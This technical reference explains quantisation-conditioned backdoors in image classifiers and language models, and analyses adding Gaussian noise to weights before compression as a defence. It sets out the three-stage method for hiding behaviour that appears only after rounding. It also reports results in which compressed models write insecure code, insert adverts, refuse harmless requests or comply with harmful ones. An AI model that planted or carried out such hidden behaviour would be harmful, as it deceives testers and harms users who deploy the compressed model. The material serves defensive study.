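# Adding Gaussian noise to model weights as a defence against behaviour hidden until compression

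## How can a model behave well until it is compressed?

A quantisation-conditioned backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a neural network to appear only after a user compresses the network to save memory. Researchers described such backdoors in image classifiers in 2021 and in large language models in 2024. Adding a little random noise to the network's weights before compression is among the defences that need the least computation. Whether this can work depends on how compression changes the weights and how much freedom it leaves the publisher to adjust them.

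### Rounding and pruning

A neural network's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Even a small language model has a billion or more. Publishers usually release models at full precision, with each weight stored in 32 or 16 bits, which takes too much memory for many users. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Llama-2-7b, a language model with seven billion weights, fills about 26 gigabytes at 32 bits and about 3.3 gigabytes at 4 bits. Popular software libraries therefore let users compress a model while loading it, with a few lines of code.

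Models are usually compressed by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives a description that covers three common formats, the 8-bit LLM.int8() and the 4-bit FP4 and NF4. The software first divides the weights into blocks and takes the largest magnitude in each block as that block's scale, s. It then divides every weight in the block by s, so they all lie between −1 and 1, and replaces each result with the nearest number on a fixed list of allowed values. Four bits can represent up to 16 values, and eight bits up to 256. When the model runs, the software multiplies by s again to get an approximation of the original weight.

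As a toy example, suppose a format allows only the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a block holds the four weights 0.80, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.05. The scale is 0.80.

| Weight | Divided by the scale | Nearest allowed value | Weight after quantisation | Rounding interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.80 | none (this weight sets the scale) |
| −0.33 | −0.41 | −0.5 | −0.40 | −0.60 to −0.20 |
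| 0.12 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

The last column gives the rounding interval, the range of full-precision values that all round to the same allowed value. Its ends lie halfway to the neighbouring allowed values, so for an allowed value αⱼ with neighbours on both sides the width is Δ = s(αⱼ₊₁ − αⱼ₋₁)/2, which is 0.40 here. Doubling the largest weight in the block doubles the width of every interval in it. Some later attacks exploit this by planting one oversized weight.

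Real intervals are far narrower. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) measured an average width of 0.00068 under LLM.int8() and 0.0070 under NF4 for Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion weights. Interval widths vary under NF4 because its allowed values are close together near zero, where most weights lie, and further apart elsewhere.

Pruning, the other common kind of compression, sets to zero the weights that seem to matter least, often those already closest to zero. Pruning half of the toy block would keep 0.80 and −0.33 and set the rest to zero. A publisher can also hide a behaviour that appears only after pruning, but most of the research is about rounding.

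### One compressed model, many originals

A second block has the weights 0.80, −0.55, −0.15 and 0.19. One weight has the opposite sign from its counterpart in the first block and another is almost four times as large, but the toy format also compresses this block to 0.80, −0.40, 0 and 0. Someone who has only the compressed version cannot tell which block it came from.

The two blocks can behave differently before compression. Suppose the model adds up the four weights and answers "yes" if the total exceeds 0.5. The first block totals 0.64 and gives "yes", while the second totals 0.29 and gives "no". After quantisation both total 0.40, so both give "no". A publisher could therefore release the first block so that users see "yes" when they test the model and get "no" when they use it after compression.

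In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) describe the full-precision models that round to a given quantised model as a box in a space with one dimension per weight. The sides of the box are the rounding intervals. They prove that two models in the same box can give different outputs. To do this, they fix an input and choose a weight to which the output is sensitive and whose interval has some width. Moving that weight within its interval changes the output but leaves the quantised model the same.

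The theorem guarantees only some difference, which may be too small to be useful. Whether a box holds both a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one has to be tested, and Egashira and colleagues say in their 2024 paper that nothing guarantees the intervals are wide enough. They were wide enough in their trials, and wider intervals seem to have allowed a larger difference in behaviour. They compared Phi-2, a small general-purpose language model, with StarCoder-1b, which writes code. Phi-2 has more weights of large magnitude, so its scales are larger and its intervals are almost twice as wide. The gap they could create between full-precision and quantised behaviour reached 80.1 percentage points for Phi-2 and 56.3 for StarCoder-1b. This is only suggestive, because the two models differ in other ways too, but it is what we would expect from the geometry.

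### Planting, fencing and cleaning

Egashira and colleagues used a three-stage method, which they adapted from earlier work on image classifiers, to find a well-behaved model inside the box of a badly behaved one.

1. The publisher trains an ordinary model until it shows the unwanted behaviour, both at full precision and after quantisation.
2. The publisher works out the rounding interval of every weight. Any model whose weights all stay inside these intervals will compress to the same misbehaving model.
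3. The publisher trains the behaviour away at full precision, using examples of good conduct. After each training step, any weight that has strayed outside its interval goes back to the nearest edge. The weight that sets the scale of each block stays fixed throughout, since a change in it would shift all the other intervals.

The resulting model behaves well as released and, by construction, quantises to exactly the first-stage model. A publisher who does not know which quantisation format users will choose can compute the intervals for several formats and keep each weight inside their overlap.

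To test how much the intervals matter, Egashira and colleagues repeated the third stage on StarCoder-1b without them. With the intervals, the full-precision model wrote secure code at least 53.2 percentage points more often than any quantised version. Without them, the gap vanished (−3.6 points) because ordinary retraining had also removed the behaviour from the quantised model. The planted behaviour therefore survives the cleaning only because billions of weights stay within narrow limits, and random noise is meant to push some of them outside those limits.

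### Who controls what

The publisher controls the weights and everything about the training. The publisher can also study the quantisation software, which is public, but cannot change it, decide whether or when a user compresses the model, or access the user's machine after the download. Dardini and colleagues distinguish an insider, such as a supplier, who knows in advance which format the customer will use, from an outsider, who posts a model on a public site such as Hugging Face and has to target common defaults. A wrong guess does not reliably protect the user. In their tests, whether a planted behaviour carried over from one format to another depended on the format and the type of model, not just the number of bits.

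With simple formats, users compress the model themselves at home. More elaborate formats need more computation, and for these a well-meaning third party commonly downloads the original, quantises it and uploads the result for others, as Egashira and colleagues note in the 2025 paper. The person who runs the model may therefore never have held the full-precision weights, and without them cannot apply a defence that acts before rounding.

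*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) describes three parties: a malicious trainer, a tester who examines the model for a public repository, and a deployer who trusts the tester, compresses the model and checks only that it is still accurate. The tester finds nothing wrong with the full-size model because the backdoor is inactive until the model is compressed. The paper's remedy is to test the model in the form in which it will run.

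Inspecting the compressed model is sound advice but harder to follow than it looks. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) gave three reasons why users would rather inspect the full-precision model. Detection tools expect 32-bit weights, quantised models can run very slowly on an ordinary computer, and a user who compresses one model in several ways has to inspect each version. Inspecting the compressed model may also miss the backdoor. When Ma and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct the image pattern that triggers a backdoor, on nine backdoored quantised classifiers, it flagged four.

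With language models, the user does not know what hidden behaviour to look for. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) describes a realistic defender who has the full-precision model, a quantised copy and a small set of harmless example texts. This defender has no trusted clean version to compare with, and does not know whether anyone has tampered with the model, by what method, or for what purpose. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. The defender cannot compute this rate, and so cannot adjust a defence until the rate falls. But the full-precision model behaves well, whatever its publisher intended, so the defender can use it as a reference for how the compressed model should behave.

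### From image classifiers to language models

The early attacks required both a compressed model and a trigger in the input. An image classifier with a conventional backdoor works normally unless an image contains a trigger, typically a small patch in one corner, in which case it assigns the image to a class the attacker chose. In an April 2021 preprint, Tian and colleagues made the trigger work only after the model was compressed, by either pruning or quantisation, with success rates above 90% in most settings.

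In the same year, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, trained classifiers for both goals at once, to answer correctly at 32 bits and wrongly after rounding. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With ResNet18, a standard classifier, the trigger worked on 11.3% of images at full precision and on 99.2% at 8 bits. A cruder variant simply cut the model's accuracy from 93.2% to 10.0%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. The method was less effective on VGG16, another standard classifier, where the trigger worked on only 30.8% of images at 8 bits, though it worked on 96.2% with the coarser rounding of 4 bits.

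Ma and colleagues (preprint August 2021, final version 2023) blamed this sort of instability on pursuing both goals at once. They planted the backdoor first, then removed it from the full-precision model while keeping the weights inside their rounding intervals, which is the core of the later three-stage construction. Across nine combinations of classifier and image dataset, the trigger worked on at most about 1% of images before quantisation and on at least 98.8% afterwards. They attacked TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running models on phones and small devices, and its counterpart PyTorch Mobile. When they reported the problem, Google's team confirmed that no change to the toolkit would fix it, because the cause is the general design of quantisation after training.

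The attack moved to language models in 2024, which widened the range of possible harm. A classifier can only put an image in the wrong class, but a language model can write insecure code, slip advertisements into its answers or refuse harmless requests. The attack also no longer needed a trigger. In the experiments of Egashira and colleagues, quantisation alone made the model misbehave on ordinary inputs.

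Their method depended on knowing each rounding interval exactly, so for a time it was unclear whether more complicated formats were safe. The obvious candidates were the k-quants, a family of 2- to 6-bit formats stored in GGUF files and used by the programs llama.cpp and ollama. In their 2025 paper, Egashira and colleagues counted over 70,000 shared k-quant models and more than 100 million downloads. A k-quant format uses the scale that minimises the rounding error of a whole group of weights, rather than simply taking the largest weight as the scale. Each weight's interval therefore depends on all the others in the group, and nobody can compute it exactly.

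Egashira and colleagues avoided this problem by using approximate ranges instead of exact intervals. They let each weight move only between its original value and its rounded value, reasoning that a weight that moves towards the value it rounds to will mostly keep rounding to it. Where they could compare, these ranges were three to four times narrower than the exact intervals, but still wide enough for the attack to work, even though the method no longer guaranteed that every weight would round to the same value. The method worked less well on two other elaborate formats, HQQ and GPTQ, where they could still plant insecure code but the advertisements appeared in only about 1% of answers.

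In January 2026 Song and colleagues made the planted behaviour stronger with contrastive training. Earlier methods trained a model towards harmful answers in the first stage and towards good ones in the last. Contrastive training also pushes the model away from the opposite kind of answer in each stage. Later in the year, Dardini and colleagues planted errors in translation models, which swapped "friend" and "foe" in up to 85% of military test messages after quantisation, and Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, extended the attack to agents, whose output is a command that other software carries out.

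### The size of the effect

The table compares some of the results without the defence. "Secure code" is the share of a model's code completions in which an automated checker found no vulnerability, so a low figure means the attack succeeded.

| Source | Model and format | Measure | Full precision | Quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 2021 | ResNet18, 8-bit | Trigger works | 0.63% | 99.71% |
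| Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | StarCoder-3b, LLM.int8() | Secure code | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | Phi-2, LLM.int8() | Secure code | 98.0% | 18.5% |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma-2b, FP4 | Refuses harmless requests | 0.73% | 39.1% |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma-2b, FP4 | Mentions McDonald's | 0.13% | 74.7% |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1-8B, five k-quants | Secure code | 99.7–100% | 13.5–20.0% |
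| Song and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, FP4 | Refuses harmless requests | 4.13% | 86.00% |
| Song and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, FP4 | Inserts an advertisement | 0% | 92.40% |
| Song and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, LLM.int8() | Complies with harmful requests | 0.96% | 97.69% |

Rounding alone does not produce such jumps. When Song and colleagues quantised the untouched Qwen model, it inserted the advertisement in 0.07% of answers, whichever format they used.

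At full precision, the manipulated models looked safer than the originals. The original StarCoder-3b wrote secure code 70.5% of the time, less often than the manipulated release. The manipulated release also scored slightly higher on HumanEval, a benchmark of programming tasks (23.6% against 20.2%), and still scored 19.8% after quantisation. Llama 3.1-8B shows the same pattern. Its secure-code rate rose from 71.5% in the original to nearly 100% in the manipulated release. In the 5-bit format that rate fell to 17.9%, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed within half a point of its full-precision score. Anyone comparing published scores would have had reason to prefer the manipulated models, and re-running HumanEval or MMLU after compression would have shown little sign of a problem.

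A publisher can also target several formats at once. Egashira and colleagues designed one Llama 3.1-8B release to target nine k-quant formats. After quantisation, its secure-code rate ranged from 11.3% to 44.4%, compared with 71.5% for the original model. In most formats, the effect was weaker than when they targeted a single format.

Two of the figures from 2026 need some care. Song and colleagues counted a harmful request as granted whenever the reply lacked a stock phrase of refusal such as "I am sorry", so evasive or useless replies also counted as successes. The model with the strongest advertising result scored 52.1% on MMLU under FP4, compared with 55.5% for the untouched Qwen model in the same format. A user with a clean copy to compare might have noticed the drop, but the defender Seo and colleagues describe does not have one.

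## Why would random noise remove a planted behaviour?

The noise defence adds one step before compression. For each full-precision weight w, the user's computer independently draws a random number ε from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. About 68% of these numbers fall within σ of zero and about 95% within 2σ. The computer adds ε to w and then quantises the sum with the usual software. The user chooses σ, the noise level, but doesn't need to train the model further or know the trigger or what the publisher planted.

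Ma and colleagues proposed this defence because the cleaning stage of their own attack had changed the weights only slightly. They conjectured that a slight random change might therefore disrupt the result. It is not obvious that this should work, because rounding already disturbs nearly every weight, and that disturbance switches the planted behaviour on. Figures in Egashira and colleagues' 2025 paper imply that NF4 moves a weight in the language model Qwen2.5-3B by 0.0018 on average. Noise with σ = 0.001 typically moves it by less than half as much. The case of a single weight helps explain how the smaller disturbance can undo the effect of the larger one.

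### One weight at a time

Suppose the allowed values are 0.010 apart and include 0, 0.010 and 0.020. The boundaries between these three lie halfway, at 0.005 and 0.015, and any weight between those boundaries rounds to 0.010. The table shows how noise with σ = 0.001 affects four such weights.

| Original weight | Distance to the boundary at 0.015 | Chance of rounding to 0.020 | Average value after noise and rounding |
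|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0105 | 4.5σ | about 3 in a million | 0.0100 |
| 0.0130 | 2σ | 2.3% | 0.0102 |
| 0.0140 | 1σ | 16% | 0.0116 |
| 0.0148 | 0.2σ | 42% | 0.0142 |

The weight at 0.0148 crosses the rounding boundary whenever the noise added to it exceeds 0.0002, which happens 42% of the time. Its average after rounding is therefore 0.58 × 0.010 + 0.42 × 0.020 = 0.0142, much closer to the original than the 0.010 it would round to without noise. The weight at 0.0105 is so far from both boundaries that noise almost never changes its rounded value.

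The noise makes the direction of the weight's error nearly random but leaves its size about the same. Without noise, the weight at 0.0148 always ends up 0.0048 too low, but with noise it is almost equally likely to end up 0.0048 too low or 0.0052 too high.

In any one compressed model, each weight gets a single noise draw, and no weight ends up at the average of 0.0142. The average still matters because a model has many weights in similar positions. If a million weights are all 0.0148, plain rounding makes their total 4,800 too low. With noise, the total is about 593 too low, and chance typically changes that figure by only about 5.

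### Coordinated and independent changes

The same arithmetic explains why noise can be harmless to the model and still harmful to the backdoor. When the weights change by small amounts d₁, d₂ and so on, the model's output changes by roughly

g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ,

where gᵢ is the sensitivity of the output to weight i. If someone has chosen every change so that its term has the same sign, the terms all add up. With n weights of equal sensitivity g and changes of equal size d, the total is ngd. If the changes are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, most of them cancel. Their variances add, so the typical size of the total is only √n × gd.

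In a large model, a coordinated change to the weights moves the output much more than independent noise of the same size, because its effect grows with the number of weights, n, rather than with √n. For a million weights, each with sensitivity 1, a coordinated change of 0.0001 per weight moves the output by 100. Independent noise ten times as large, with σ = 0.001, typically moves it by about 1.

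Rounding a backdoored model's weights changes them in a coordinated way, because it discards all the small adjustments from the publisher's cleaning stage at once. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) present evidence in *Quantization as a Malicious Task* that this change is structured rather than random.

Adding noise before rounding turns part of this coordinated error into independent error. The coordinated part grows with n, while the independent part grows only with √n, so the noise helps the user even when it makes the errors in single weights slightly larger. The full-precision model tolerates the noise for the same reason.

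### How much of the rounding error remains

Engineers use the word "dither" for noise added before rounding. The theory of dither gives the size of the effect for an even grid, where neighbouring allowed values are all Δ apart.

On such a grid, the rounding error repeats with every step. It is zero at an allowed value, falls to −Δ/2 as the weight rises towards the next boundary, jumps to +Δ/2 as the weight crosses, and then falls again. A sawtooth of this kind is a sum of sine waves:

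error(w) = −(Δ/π) × [sin(2πw/Δ) − ½ sin(4πw/Δ) + ⅓ sin(6πw/Δ) − …]

Averaging over Gaussian noise shrinks each wave without shifting it. It multiplies the k-th wave by exp(−2π²k²σ²/Δ²), so finer waves shrink faster as the noise grows. The first wave is the largest and shrinks the least, so its factor, exp(−2π²σ²/Δ²), roughly measures how much systematic error remains.

The share of weights that change value depends on how far the weights are from the boundaries. If weights are spread evenly across their intervals and σ is small compared with Δ, noise moves a share of about √(2/π) × σ/Δ, or 0.8σ/Δ, across a boundary. This formula overestimates the share for larger noise, where the exact share is the average of min(1, |ε|/Δ).

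Both results depend only on the ratio σ/Δ, so the same noise can be strong for one format and weak for another. The last three columns below were calculated for this reference from the average interval widths in Qwen2.5-3B, which are 0.00068 for LLM.int8() and 0.00701 for NF4.

| Format | σ | σ/Δ | Weights that change value | Main component left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | 0.0001 | 0.15 | 12% | 65% |
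| LLM.int8() | 0.001 | 1.5 | 74% | almost none |
| NF4 | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 1% | more than 99% |
| NF4 | 0.001 | 0.14 | 11% | 67% |
| NF4 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 73% | almost none |

The calculation uses the average width for every interval, treats weights as evenly spread within their intervals, and leaves out any effect of the noise on a block's scale. The last column describes the rounding error, not the planted behaviour. If 65% of the component remains, the attack success rate won't necessarily fall to 65% of its old value, because behaviour can change abruptly as weights change.

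For LLM.int8(), the calculation fits the general pattern of test results. Egashira and colleagues tested the defence on Phi-2 in their 2024 paper. Noise with σ = 0.0001 restored only a little of the lost code security, while σ = 0.001 restored nearly all of it. The comparison is loose because Phi-2 has its own interval widths.

Ma and colleagues explained the effect by looking at the quantised weights. After they added a small amount of noise, an 8-bit weight stored as the integer 54 might become 53 or 55, and almost no weight moved by more than one step. The same noise had little effect on the full-precision model, where the trigger still almost never worked. They concluded that one-step shifts were enough to disrupt the backdoor without noticeably reducing accuracy.

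The dither calculation supports this explanation by showing that noise can remove almost all the coordinated error while changing individual weights only slightly. At σ = 0.4Δ, about 32% of weights round to a different value and fewer than one in 500 moves by more than one step, but only about 4% of the error's main component remains.

### Why noise works better on NF4 than this predicts

For NF4, the calculation underestimates the effect of noise. It predicts that σ = 0.001 leaves two-thirds of the main component in place, which suggests a weak defence. In tests, however, Egashira and colleagues found that 0.001 was the best noise level for Qwen2.5-3B, and they reported that noise protects k-quants as well as it protects formats such as NF4. Yang and colleagues found that the same noise level reduced planted advertising in an NF4 copy of Gemma-2B, a small language model, to its normal rate.

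The mismatch may be larger for Llama 3.1-8B, where Egashira and colleagues found that σ = 0.0001 was already enough. The 4-bit k-quant moves each weight by about 0.00058 on average. On an even grid, the average move is a quarter of the spacing, which would make the spacing about 0.0023. Noise of 0.0001 would then change the rounded values of only about 3% of the weights and leave 96% of the main component. These figures are rough because k-quant grids are not quite even and their scales can shift, but the simple account is clearly incomplete.

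Noise may remove a planted behaviour partly because the behaviour needs most of the coordinated shift to appear at all. Yang and colleagues found that partly undoing the shift can be enough to suppress the behaviour. Losing a third of the main component might then weaken the behaviour by far more than a third. The assumptions behind the calculation also fail in ways that make noise more effective.

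NF4's intervals are narrow near zero, where noise has the most effect, so using the average width can understate that effect. Suppose half the weights have intervals 0.004 wide and half have intervals 0.010 wide. At σ = 0.001, about 14% of the weights change value, compared with 11% if every interval had the average width of 0.007. In the narrow half, only 29% of the main component remains. If the weights that carry the planted behaviour mostly have narrow intervals, noise will weaken it more than the average width suggests.

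The attack depends on keeping the largest weight in each block fixed, but the noise changes that weight too. In the toy block from the previous section, the largest weight was 0.80 and two of the rounding boundaries were at 0.20 and 0.60. If noise raises the largest weight to 0.84, those boundaries move to 0.21 and 0.63. A weight near a boundary can then round to a different value even if almost no noise was added to it.

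Noise's effect on the scales is probably modest under NF4. About one weight in 64 sets a scale, and a change of 0.001 in that weight moves the other boundaries in its block by less than 0.001. The effect may be larger for k-quants, whose scales depend on a whole group of weights. Egashira and colleagues normally hold the weights that matter most for the scales fixed during the cleaning stage. When they let training change those weights too, the share of answers with planted advertising fell from 78.1% to 4.7% in the 4-bit version of Llama 3.1-8B and from 84.6% to 1.7% in the 5-bit version, but only from 80.5% to 57.1% in the 6-bit version. This evidence is indirect, because the weights were changed by training rather than noise, but it shows that some of these backdoors depend heavily on scales that noise would disturb.

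The attack leaves weights unevenly distributed within their intervals. When cleaning pushes a weight outside its interval, the weight is put back at the nearest edge, so weights collect at the edges towards which cleaning was pushing them. Even very weak noise moves about half of these weights across the edge, in the direction that makes the model behave well.

If weights were spread evenly across NF4 intervals 0.00701 wide, and cleaning raised every weight by 0.0005 without keeping it in its interval, about 7% of the weights would cross into the next interval. Each of those would gain 0.00701 after rounding, so the average gain across all the weights would be 0.0005, the same as before rounding. This is consistent with the StarCoder-1b experiment, in which retraining without the interval constraint also removed the behaviour from the quantised model.

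The attack prevents this by holding that 7% at the edge of their intervals. Noise with σ = 0.001 pushes half of them across anyway. Few weights cross in the other direction, because cleaning has also moved weights away from the opposite edge. About 9.3% of the weights move up a step and 2.8% move down, for an average rise of 0.00045, which is 90% of what cleaning would have produced without the intervals. Because this rise is coordinated across weights, its effect grows in proportion to n, while the effect of the random part of the movement grows only in proportion to √n.

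In this example the noise works even though σ is only a seventh of the interval width. Its effect depends on how σ compares with the distance that cleaning moved the weights, which is probably small. In their advertising experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, Egashira and colleagues trained once through the data, in batches of 32 examples, with a learning rate of 0.000005. Their poisoned dataset had about 5,200 examples in the 2024 work. If the later runs used the same number, cleaning took roughly 160 steps. AdamW, the optimiser they used, usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. The total movement would then be at most about 0.0008, well below the average NF4 width and slightly below the noise level that worked best.

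The effect should be weaker for k-quants, where the attack lets a weight move only between its original value and its rounded value. A weight that cleaning pushes away from its rounded value therefore stays where it started, short of the rounding edge. The gap on the opposite side still forms. In the same example, noise would pass on about 40% of the cleaning instead of 90%.

These calculations are also this reference's own, and they simplify a great deal. Real training moves different weights by different amounts, and the result depends on how many weights stop exactly at an edge. Researchers could test the explanation on a manipulated model. If it is right, most of the weights that change value under weak noise should be ones that cleaning had pushed against an edge, and resetting only those weights should restore much of the planted behaviour.

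### Why too much noise damages the model

The √n argument applies only to small weight changes, for which the output changes roughly in proportion. Larger changes also have a second effect that does not cancel, so the argument does not justify adding a lot of noise to break up the coordinated error.

Training leaves a model near a low point of its loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Close to a low point, moving a weight in either direction tends to raise the loss, by an amount proportional to the square of the move. If hᵢ is the curvature of the loss for weight i, independent noise raises the loss on average by about

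½σ²(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ).

Since the curvatures are mostly positive, this total grows with n rather than √n. It also grows with the square of σ, so ten times as much noise does about a hundred times as much damage. Noise that is harmless at σ = 0.001 can therefore ruin the model at 0.01. Beyond that point the approximation fails, because the noise becomes comparable in size to the weights. In LLM.int8(), the allowed values are about 1/127 of the scale apart, so an average width of 0.00068 implies that the scale, which is set by the largest weight in a block, is typically about 0.09. Noise of 0.01 is more than a tenth of that, and most weights are much smaller than the largest.

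The quantised model contains error from both the noise and the rounding. If the weights are spread uniformly between evenly spaced grid points, the average squared error in a weight is exactly σ² + Δ²/12, where Δ²/12 is the error from rounding alone. The table gives the square root of this sum as the typical error for the Qwen2.5-3B widths.

| Format | No noise | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 |
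|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |
| NF4 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0023 | 0.0102 |

At σ = 0.001, the error under NF4 grows by about an eighth, because rounding to 4 bits was already much coarser than the noise. Under LLM.int8() the error grows fivefold, but it is still half that of NF4 without noise. This is a reason to expect little loss of ability in either format at that noise level. At σ = 0.01, the noise is larger than the rounding error in both formats, so a user gains almost nothing by choosing the more precise one.

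Ma and colleagues found that, in image classifiers, the trigger's success rate fell, rose, and then fell again as they increased the noise. During the rise, the trigger also began to work on the noisy full-precision model. They attribute this to stronger noise cancelling the cleaning stage, which brings back the backdoored model the publisher started from.

The idea that the noise literally cancelled the cleaning is hard to reconcile with the √n argument, since independent noise has no tendency to point against the cleaning. More likely, the cleaning suppressed the trigger only close to the exact weights at which training stopped, while the backdoor beneath it tolerated larger changes to the weights. Moderate noise could then disrupt the cleaning before it disrupted the backdoor. With still more noise, the trigger stopped working again, but by then the classifier was also getting ordinary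 images wrong.

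## Has noise worked in tests, and what did it cost?

In tests on language models, noise with σ = 0.001 has usually removed most of the planted behaviour while lowering the model's ability scores by a few points at most. On image classifiers, noise has worked well with 8-bit compression and unevenly with 4-bit. Noise with σ = 0.0001 was often too weak, and σ = 0.01 left three language models almost or entirely unable to write working code.

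Ma and colleagues proposed the defence and were the first to test it. Egashira and colleagues credit them in their 2024 paper, but in their 2025 paper they attribute the defence to Shu and others, whose 2023 work supplied the poisoned training examples used in the 2025 paper.

### Image classifiers

Ma and colleagues tested noise on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, VGG16 and the deeper ResNet50, which they compressed to 8 bits with PyTorch Mobile. Without noise, the trigger worked on about 99.5% of images in the compressed VGG16. As the noise grew, the trigger's success rate in this model fell, rose and fell again. Accuracy on ordinary images held steady until that final fall.

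Yang and colleagues ran a wider test in 2026. They applied the three-stage method of Egashira and colleagues to VGG13, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, using CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. They averaged results over at least three runs. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of triggered images on which the backdoor worked after compression, and the figure in brackets is accuracy on ordinary images.

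| Classifier and images | Bits | No noise | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 97.0 (92.9) | 13.4 (92.4) | 8.6 (92.3) | 2.5 (88.9) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 97.5 (94.3) | 7.9 (94.1) | 6.8 (94.0) | 43.1 (89.5) |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 97.3 (93.6) | 18.7 (93.1) | 5.8 (92.8) | 1.2 (84.3) |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 97.9 (62.7) | 51.5 (62.1) | 28.0 (61.9) | 34.6 (45.5) |
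| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 98.0 (49.7) | 12.0 (48.0) | 6.5 (48.1) | 0.6 (1.3) |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 96.6 (92.7) | 84.6 (92.7) | 38.7 (92.7) | 17.2 (88.9) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 97.5 (93.8) | 93.5 (93.5) | 31.4 (93.4) | 67.7 (88.4) |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 97.3 (92.9) | 97.0 (92.5) | 82.8 (91.5) | 32.8 (69.8) |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 4 | 97.7 (58.2) | 87.9 (57.4) | 56.7 (56.9) | 51.4 (38.2) |
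| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet | 4 | 98.2 (32.6) | 97.9 (32.6) | 25.1 (27.5) | 9.7 (1.3) |

At 8 bits, noise with σ = 0.001 cut the trigger's success rate to below 9% in four of the five cases and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. This is a large reduction, but an attacker whose trigger still works on one image in fifteen can try more images. QVec, the weight correction that Yang and colleagues propose in the same paper, brought the rate below 1% in all five cases.

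With the same noise at 4 bits, the trigger still worked on 25% to 83% of images. The gap between neighbouring allowed values is about 17 times as wide at 4 bits as at 8, so σ = 0.001 is a much smaller fraction of it. In all five cases, noise of 0.001 at 4 bits left a stronger backdoor than noise of 0.0001 at 8 bits, as expected from the σ/Δ calculation. Adding more noise was a poor remedy because it reduced accuracy. For MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, the trigger's success fell to a third only at σ = 0.01, which also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 23 points.

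Noise was also less reliable against the older attack of Hong and colleagues, which trains for both goals at once.

### Why the trigger came back

The rebound in Ma and colleagues' experiment shows that more noise is not always safer. During the rebound, the trigger also worked on the noisy model before compression. The noise had therefore removed a backdoor that needed quantisation and exposed an ordinary one that works at any precision.

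The ordinary backdoor was left over from the first stage of the attack. Suppose the trigger pushes the classifier towards the attacker's class with a force of 10, and cleaning adds an opposing force of 12. The trigger works if the difference exceeds 1. These invented numbers show how the success rate can fall, rise and fall again:

| Noise before rounding | Push from the trigger | Opposing push from cleaning | Does the trigger work? |
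|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 (rounding erases it) | Yes |
| Low | 10 | 11 (mostly preserved) | No |
| Moderate | 9 | 7 (damaged by noise) | Yes |
| High | 1 | 1 | No, but the classifier is failing too |

This pattern can occur only if the cleaning is more fragile than the backdoor it suppresses. That is plausible because the first stage trains the backdoor to survive rounding, while the cleaning makes small adjustments that must fit inside the rounding intervals.

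Yang and colleagues found a similar rise in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Between σ = 0.001 and σ = 0.01, the trigger's success rate rose from 6.8% to 43.1% at 8 bits and from 31.4% to 67.7% at 4 bits. VGG13 and MobileNetV2 showed no rebound at the levels tested. It is unclear whether the cause is the same, because the sweep gives success rates only for compressed models. The ResNet-18 classifiers had also lost about five points of accuracy at σ = 0.01, which would have given some warning to a user watching only accuracy. Ma and colleagues' classifiers had lost almost none, so such a user would have had hardly any warning.

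### Insecure code

In 2024, Egashira and colleagues tested the noise defence on a version of Phi-2 that they had trained to write insecure code once it was compressed to 8 bits with LLM.int8(). The table gives their full results as percentages. TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| σ | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, 8-bit | HumanEval, full precision | HumanEval, 8-bit | TruthfulQA, full precision | TruthfulQA, 8-bit |
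|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 40.6 | 36.9 |
| 0.0001 | 97.9 | 32.6 | 48.8 | 47.0 | 40.4 | 37.3 |
| 0.001 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 48.0 | 47.8 | 40.4 | 39.7 |
| 0.01 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 9.8 | 13.8 | 17.7 | 17.7 |

With σ = 0.001, the compressed model wrote secure code almost as often as the full-precision one. It also scored 47.8% on HumanEval, against 43.6% without noise. The score rose because noise changes which model rounding produces, not because it improves a model's programming. Plain rounding recovers the model from the first stage of the attack, which had learned to write insecure code and was slightly worse at programming. Rounding after noise gives something close to the cleaned model, which scores 48.7% at full precision.

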